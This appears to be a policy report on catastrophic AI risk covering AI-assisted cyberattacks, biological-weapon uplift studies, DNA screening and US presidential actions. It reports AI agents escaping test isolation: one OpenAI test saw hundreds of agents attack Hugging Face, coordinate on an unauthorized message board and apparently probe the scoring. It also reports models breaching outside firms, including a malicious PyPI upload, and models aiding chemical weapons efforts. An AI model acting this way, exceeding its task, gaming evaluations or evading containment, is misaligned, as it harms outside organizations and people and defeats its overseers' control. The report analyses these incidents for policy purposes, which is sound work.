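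These flaws were in products that people use, so they provide evidence that a simulation cannot. But an attacker may be unable to reach a flaw or exploit it, and the total came from the company that built the model. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists signed a letter against federal restrictions on the newer Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). If they were right, the ability does not depend on any one company's model.

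Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on June 11 that Mythos had needed only hours to get into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and U.S. Cyber Command. The NSA declined to comment to the Associated Press.

An unnamed US official later gave a narrower account, saying the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that this happened in a red-team test, an authorized exercise in which an organization attacks its own defenses. Shashank Joshi, whose article in *The Economist* helped spread Warner's remark, warned readers not to take it literally. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA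 wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, he thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions. Warner was also relaying someone else's account while arguing for mandatory testing of new models.

The official's version is easier to believe, but it also leaves out how serious the flaws were and how much access the testers had at the start. Many organizations find vulnerabilities whenever they test their own systems, so the claim adds little to the published test results until the government releases more details.

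### Attacks that people ordered

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. Outsiders could not check this estimate because Anthropic released few technical details. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model reported some passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators still had to check its output. The known harm was stolen information, not destruction or injury, so the campaign fell well short of a catastrophe.

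A year later, less skilled attackers had similar tools. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, free software that connects language models to hacking tools and automates several stages of an intrusion. Attackers had used it since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to the alert's text in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). In one campaign, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that this figure covers attempts, not confirmed breaches. The original developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available.

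By the end of November, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. It would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Foreign governments gave more detail about individual cases, including the attacks on Canada and the European Commission (WXXI News, 2026, *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack*) and on Britain's benefits department (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

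| Attack | Reported harm | Evidence that AI contributed | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, detected October 22, 2026 | Several applications shut down; most back by November 19 | The Commission called it AI-assisted | No |
| Canada's foreign ministry, discovered November 25 | Export-permit system offline for a few days; any data theft still unknown | Ministers cited signs of AI-enabled tools | No |
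| UK Department for Work and Pensions, late November | Online services down for days; benefit and pension payments continued | The government inferred it from the attack's speed and nature | No |
| Binance cryptocurrency exchange, October 29 | $6.3 billion stolen | Experts suspect it; no public finding | The sum is, but AI's part is unproven |

The evidence of AI's role is often indirect. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament that the attack on the benefits department was AI-enabled, but he did not describe what the AI had done, and his office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested it. Ordinary automated software can also work very fast. Similar caution applies to a series of outages in the United States in mid-November, which affected Microsoft 365, air traffic and several large banks. The outages began around the time of the FBI's alert, but no evidence has emerged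 that links them to ARTEX, according to Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*

The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but the attackers exploited old weaknesses and had no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked. The attacks differed in speed, persistence and cost, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. This suggests that AI has so far made attacks more frequent without making the worst ones much worse. The NCSC expects this to change, and considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

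The Binance theft is the only one of these attacks above $1 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea (Help Net Security, *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea*, 2026). *Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, reports that other companies froze about $3 billion of the stolen money, but the thieves moved $2.4 billion out of reach. That $2.4 billion alone is more than twice the dollar threshold, and stolen cryptocurrency probably counts as lost property under the FRONTIER Act.

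For the theft to count as catastrophic AI harm, a frontier model must also have contributed materially to it. Security experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive employees (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). The analytics firm Chainalysis saw signs of automation in how the thieves moved the money, but automation need not involve AI. The same North Korean group stole $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, more than a year before the models in AISI's tests appeared. Since thefts of this size were already possible, the important question is how many more AI will enable.

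### Attacks that nobody ordered

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability in an environment that should have kept them isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorized. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked. The attack had one direct victim, with no reported casualties and no known loss near $1 billion.

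On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests that were set up incorrectly. The earliest breach was in April. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The breaches were serious for the organizations involved but far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

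Government testers at AISI had the same problem. They had given agents internet access for a cyber evaluation, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people beyond the limits of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened control over internet access and added real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

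In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites. One case involved a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled Americans. Such a portal handles information and administration, not treatment, so a break-in would most likely expose records or delay claims. That harm would count toward the 50 casualties only if it interrupted care badly enough to kill or seriously injure patients.

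The Hugging Face attack clearly went beyond what OpenAI allowed. To count as a loss of control, it must also have been hard to stop. OpenAI could not stop the attack until it knew its own agents were responsible, which it realized on July 20, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. NotPetya did most of its damage within hours, so a nine-day delay would be far too long for an attack of that kind.

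One possible conclusion is that these incidents were engineering mistakes. The evaluators had asked the models to hack something and had failed to isolate the test from the outside world, so better isolation should fix the problem. The incidents also give little support to the fear of an AI system that pursues power over the long term or resists being shut down.

On the other hand, the organizations that failed to contain their agents were among the best equipped in the world to do so, and at least three failed within a span of months. Their agents also ignored the limits of the task in ways the evaluators had not expected. An agent can cause great damage without a hostile aim. If the malicious PyPI package had reached 15,000 systems instead of 15 and erased their data, the owners' losses would have been the same whatever the model was trying to do.

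The incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions and harm outsiders, but weak evidence about how often this could become catastrophic. Most occurred in tests, where developers keep detailed records, so similar behavior by an agent that a customer runs might be harder to notice.

### Encryption as a shared weakness

Most organizations rely on the same few encryption methods to keep data secret and to prove that messages and software are genuine. A practical way to break one of them could expose a large part of the economy at once, which is why some of the most closely watched news of 2026 was about mathematics.

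On December 2, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on recent AI advances, confirming that US developers had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies concluded that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). They did not say which systems were affected or give a timetable or technical requirements for upgrades, according to The Paypers. They expected the underlying AI capabilities to spread to criminals and foreign adversaries.

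The same day, the NSA described the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, as a "significant threat". The two statements are compatible, because the words "immediate and widespread" leave open a narrower danger now or a broad one later. The NSA has particular reason to worry about the future, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and upgrading the encryption cannot protect copies already stolen.

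Anthropic had also reported that week that its unreleased models had helped find a method that would, in theory, let a quantum computer solve some of the problems behind two new encryption standards faster than earlier methods. The method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and is far slower than existing methods at realistic sizes, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics that both standards use, but had no practical consequences for today's systems.

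The agencies did not name the affected systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether these papers were among the discoveries that concerned the agencies. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal". But Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that independent experts said current encryption was not broken.

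No public evidence connects any loss to these discoveries. If one of them did lead to a practical attack, the most destructive use might be forging digital signatures rather than reading secrets. Computers use these signatures, which depend on the same kind of mathematics, to check that an update really comes from its supplier. An attacker who could forge them might distribute malware as a trusted update to millions of machines. NotPetya's creators had to break into a supplier to do something similar.

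### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the supplier, which has some advantages. The supplier can read all of its own code, while an outsider often cannot. It can also test the product before release, and a single fix can protect every customer who installs it. Over time, there might be fewer serious flaws left to find. Project Glasswing was based on this reasoning. The specialists who opposed restrictions on Mythos also relied on it, fearing that the government would take good tools away from defenders while foreign adversaries continued to advance.

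Some evidence supports them. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used frontier models to look for security mistakes in its own cloud systems. Security controls can also still stop a capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, a hardened network, although that network did not stop the next model.

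Once a flaw is found, the supplier still has to write and test a patch, and each customer has to install it, sometimes on equipment that cannot be offline for long. Attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong and target anyone who has not installed it. If 10,000 organizations use a program and 95 percent of them install a patch within a week, 500 remain exposed. A human team might attack only a few of those 500 before the rest install the patch, but a group with AI agents could try them all in a day. Haigh advised British organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. A bank may be able to do that, but a small hospital may depend on an old scanner that it cannot afford to replace.

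Defenders also have limited time before attackers get equivalent models. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested trailed the frontier in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so users could remove any safeguards. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the current gap holds, an open-weight model of similar ability could appear between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation from tests that were easier than Zero Energy.

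Defenders may gain as much from AI as attackers in the long run, but the gains will be uneven. Large software suppliers and well-funded companies can adopt new tools quickly. Local governments, small hospitals and companies with old equipment will take longer, and may well face cheap, automated attacks before they have adopted them. The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on who gets early access to a new model and how fast they act on what they find. Even if a supplier finds a flaw six months before attackers do, customers still running the old version when the attacks begin will be vulnerable.

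## How much could AI help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

No investigator has publicly linked a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack to help from an AI model, so the evidence comes almost entirely from tests. In the largest public experiment, mid-2025 models gave novices little or no advantage in the laboratory. Anthropic says its 2026 models can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but outsiders have not confirmed this.

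### Uplift over what people could already do

Uplift is how much AI increases a person's chance of making a weapon, compared with using search engines, textbooks and videos. In *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe how their biosecurity nonprofit now tries to measure whether a model expands harmful capabilities, since a model's knowledge of biology alone is weak evidence that it does.

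The risk a model adds depends as much on an attacker's starting chance of success as on how much the model raises it. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of success and a model triples it. The expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.02. If ten trained groups each have a 1-in-50 chance and a model raises it only to 1 in 40, the expected number rises by 0.05. There are far more novices than trained groups, but most novices would fail even with good advice. The figures are invented, but they show why policymakers ask about the two separately.

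A weapons effort has roughly four stages: planning, getting materials, laboratory work and delivery. A chatbot can help most directly with planning, and it can answer questions when laboratory work goes wrong. It cannot supply materials or manual skill, and failure at any stage ends the effort. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its later nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, in 1995, killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

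Policymakers also distinguish known agents from novel ones. Others have already made the known agents, so a less skilled person has something to copy, but health agencies may have tests, treatments or vaccines ready for them. A novel agent might get past those defenses, though very few people have the expertise to develop one. Most of the research concerns biology because a contagious disease, unlike a chemical, can spread far beyond the people first exposed.

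### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. The trial used a harmless virus.

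Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). A gap of one person is far too small to suggest that the models hurt performance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with a model and 55.3 percent without.

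The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, which would raise a 20 percent chance to 28 percent. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because the researchers added it only after so few people finished the tasks. But participants with models also got further through the intermediate steps, which makes some benefit more plausible than none.

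The low completion rates are the trial's main weakness. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. They calculated that, with the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It could therefore easily have missed a moderate benefit.

A completion rate of 5 or 6 percent also doesn't measure how many novices could make a weapon. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and they divided the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. A real attacker would have to arrange all of that, but could take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help, none of which the trial's rules allowed.

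### What the developers report

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological or chemical weapons. The company called this a precaution. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer.

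Anthropic now uses two thresholds. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. These people resemble the participants in the trial. A model reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon.

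Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, places the model above the first threshold and below the second, though the company holds this judgment "with some uncertainty". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July. In the June card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called its conclusion about novel weapons much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

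Anthropic has also changed the wording of the second threshold. It used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of company policies. Under the newer wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems closer to the old threshold than to the new one. Mythos 5 might therefore have been harder to place below the threshold under the earlier wording.

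Outsiders have little evidence to check these judgments against. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which relies on public evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but notes that Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of that conclusion. Developers have good reason to withhold test details that could help an attacker, but they can share them privately with a reviewer. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. The risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6, which is older and less capable than the Mythos 5 models.

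The thresholds describe what a model could do without safeguards. The public normally gets a version with safeguards, but these are imperfect. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly supported chemical weapons efforts "in small ways" while operating a computer. The tests did not show whether this help would have made any practical difference. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also disclosed in August that its contractors' platforms had lacked biological safeguards for eleven months, though its review found no clearly concerning misuse.

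### How reassuring is the trial?

One reason for reassurance is that AI was much less helpful in actual laboratory work than written tests had suggested. Models were already outscoring experts on some biology benchmarks before the trial began. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core sequence, compared with 12 percent of the internet group. Both groups did worse than predicted, and the large benefit forecast for AI did not appear. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. A newer model that still answers in text may not remove that obstacle.

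One reason for concern is that participants used models older than GPT-5 for most of the trial and got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before it ended. Some failures also came from the models' mistakes, since they often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Better models can correct such mistakes even if they cannot teach manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from frontier models.

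Anthropic found that its 2025 models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research and that its current ones are more able to complete complex scientific work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's account and the trial's results could both be true if the models improved enough in a year. But no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models, so the claim about current models rests mainly on the developers' own assessments.

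The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so it does not measure how much AI helps skilled users. A trained biologist may gain more than a novice from the same model, because they can ask more precise questions and recognize wrong answers, or may gain less because they have less to learn.

Some evidence suggests that skilled people want this help. In September 2026, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for advanced biological work that could aid weapons development. It said it had banned the accounts. One case involved a military institution doing gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The company told the Times it did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research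 into a weapon. The cases are better evidence that researchers want AI's help than that it makes them more capable, since they do not establish what the researchers could have done without Claude.

The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory. It provides weak evidence about novices with current models and almost none about trained groups. Policymakers would learn far more from repeating the trial with newer models, more participants and some experienced biologists than from another set of written questions.

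### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The federal government can act on the physical steps of making a weapon before the dispute over how much AI helps is settled. For example, screening orders for custom DNA, which many biologists buy from commercial suppliers, is useful whether a customer's plan came from a chatbot or a textbook. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a supplier can compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer seems suspicious, before deciding to fill, delay or reject the order.

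Concern about these orders long predates chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002 and that private organizations were developing screening software by the mid-2000s. Many suppliers have screened voluntarily since then, but they bear the cost and sometimes turn away sales. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that competitors who skip screening may win those orders.

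In April 2024, a Biden administration framework made federal funding for life-science research conditional on buying synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the federal health department's ASPR page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late.

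Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen orders with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also run adversarial tests on the suppliers. Violators can immediately lose funding and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027.

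According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a later administration could revise the whole policy.

It also leaves out private buyers. Suppliers that serve both markets may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. Congress could close this gap. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, S. 3741, would require screening by all suppliers that sell to US customers, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*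 (2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in its term.

Mandatory screening of DNA orders has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for it in June, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support is more telling than the AI executives' because the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers, although the manufacturers would also benefit from a law that binds their less careful competitors.

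Even a strong American law would not cover every supplier. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies might adopt American standards to keep selling in the American market. Companies with no American customers lack that incentive. Sentinel Bio, a funder that also supported the novice trial, wants more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Meeting that target could still leave almost one in five providers not doing both.

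Screening will also need regular updates, because AI can help design sequences that look less like known threats. It does not address chemical weapons. A July 2026 federal policy prohibits several kinds of high-risk pathogen research and calls for a White House group to monitor developments in AI and biology, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The task force that Trump announced in October is also studying biosecurity. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whether it began naturally or in a laboratory.

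## What have presidents done about catastrophic AI risk?

Two presidents have tried to limit catastrophic AI risk by executive action since October 2023. Joe Biden required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and Donald Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office. Most of Trump's measures came in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find security flaws. His administration asks companies for access, audits and warnings but does not legally require them. In June, however, it used export controls to force one company's models off the market. A presidential task force has until February 2027 to recommend next steps.

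### Biden's reporting requirement

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. Any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

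Biden's order singled out three dangerous abilities: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The FRONTIER Act lists much the same dangers. But Biden's order set no casualty or damage threshold, and it gave officials no new power to stop a release. A developer whose model did badly in a test had to report the result but could still release the model.

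Most of the order told federal agencies what to do about a much wider range of problems, including discrimination, privacy and job losses. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, finds only two principal kinds of regulation for AI and cloud companies in the order. One was the reporting duty for developers. The other would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models.

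The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. In October 2024, Biden signed a national-security memorandum, NSM-25. It directed the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to test at least two frontier models before release if their developers agreed. It also directed the NSA to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months.

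### Deregulation with national-security testing

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, undo whatever obstructed American AI leadership, and write a plan. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) came out in July 2025 and aimed for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. It asked agencies to find and remove rules that hindered AI and encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

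The plan also warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national-security risks, particularly through cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for these risks. It proposed mandatory DNA screening for institutions with federal funding, a requirement the White House adopted in November 2026. It also proposed preparing for AI incidents within the government's existing emergency procedures. It treated unpredictable models mainly as a problem for the military and other users who need reliable systems, and recommended research into how to understand and control these models.

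These were all recommendations to agencies. They placed no duty on developers, and an agency short of money or staff could put them off. Even so, the security provisions show that the two administrations disagreed less about the dangers than about regulation. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted in a hearing paper that the plan also matched many recommendations from an earlier bipartisan report, including better evaluation of AI. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who led the work on that report, later sponsored the rival FRONTIER and AI Kill Switch bills.

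### Two directives after Mythos

Trump's approach changed after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. By early May, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CAISI made new agreements with developers that let it evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

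Later that month, the White House invited top AI executives to the signing of an executive order, then abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version set the limit at 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

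Trump signed that version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Most of it concerns defense against hacking. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian federal systems and to help other organizations, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get better security tools. The Treasury Department had the same 30 days to lead the effort to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The order also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

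Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which frontier models are "covered", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The public release could come much later. Because the definition depends entirely on hacking ability, a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

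The order binds agencies but sets no penalty for a developer that refuses access. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies in early August about the voluntary framework but kept its text private. Outsiders therefore don't know exactly what the companies agreed to do.

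On June 5 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which replaced Biden's NSM-25. It directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure their systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Agencies had 120 days to draft standard testing methods and arrange to help willing companies protect their models from theft.

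The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially change a system that American forces rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. Observers largely saw the contract requirement as a response to the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

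Commanders have good reason to want that assurance in a war. But a developer that found a dangerous fault in a deployed model might also need permission to fix it, and the memorandum sets out no procedure for that case. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called the memorandum's civil-liberties provisions lip service. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* described the two June directives as the latest shift by an administration struggling to settle on a clear policy.

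### The White House accord

Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations during tests. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, Trump also ordered the government that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

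Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
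- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The auditors must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", a narrower question than whether they are good enough. An auditor could approve a filter that blocks every question about 50 known pathogens, even if the model freely helps with pathogens that are not on the list. The accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard points out. It also gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable, the same gap Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' own safety frameworks.

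Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord created no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that writing the four steps into law might later make sense.

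The accord originally had no timetable. On December 3, administration officials and the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, met and agreed on some deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for detecting models that enter systems unexpectedly. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement that gives these details.

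The dates make the accord easier to check, since a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the published milestones include no deadline for finishing the first audit and no promise to publish the results. A company could meet every milestone before an outsider has found out whether its controls work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and former AI czar David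 Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government, according to Hindustan Times.

The White House had not published the charter when it announced the force, so early accounts relied on copies seen by The Wall Street Journal and Politico. Those accounts describe an assignment that covers biosecurity, water supplies, finance, energy, transportation, agriculture and emergency services. According to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, the force may consider automated alerts and a legal duty for AI companies to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

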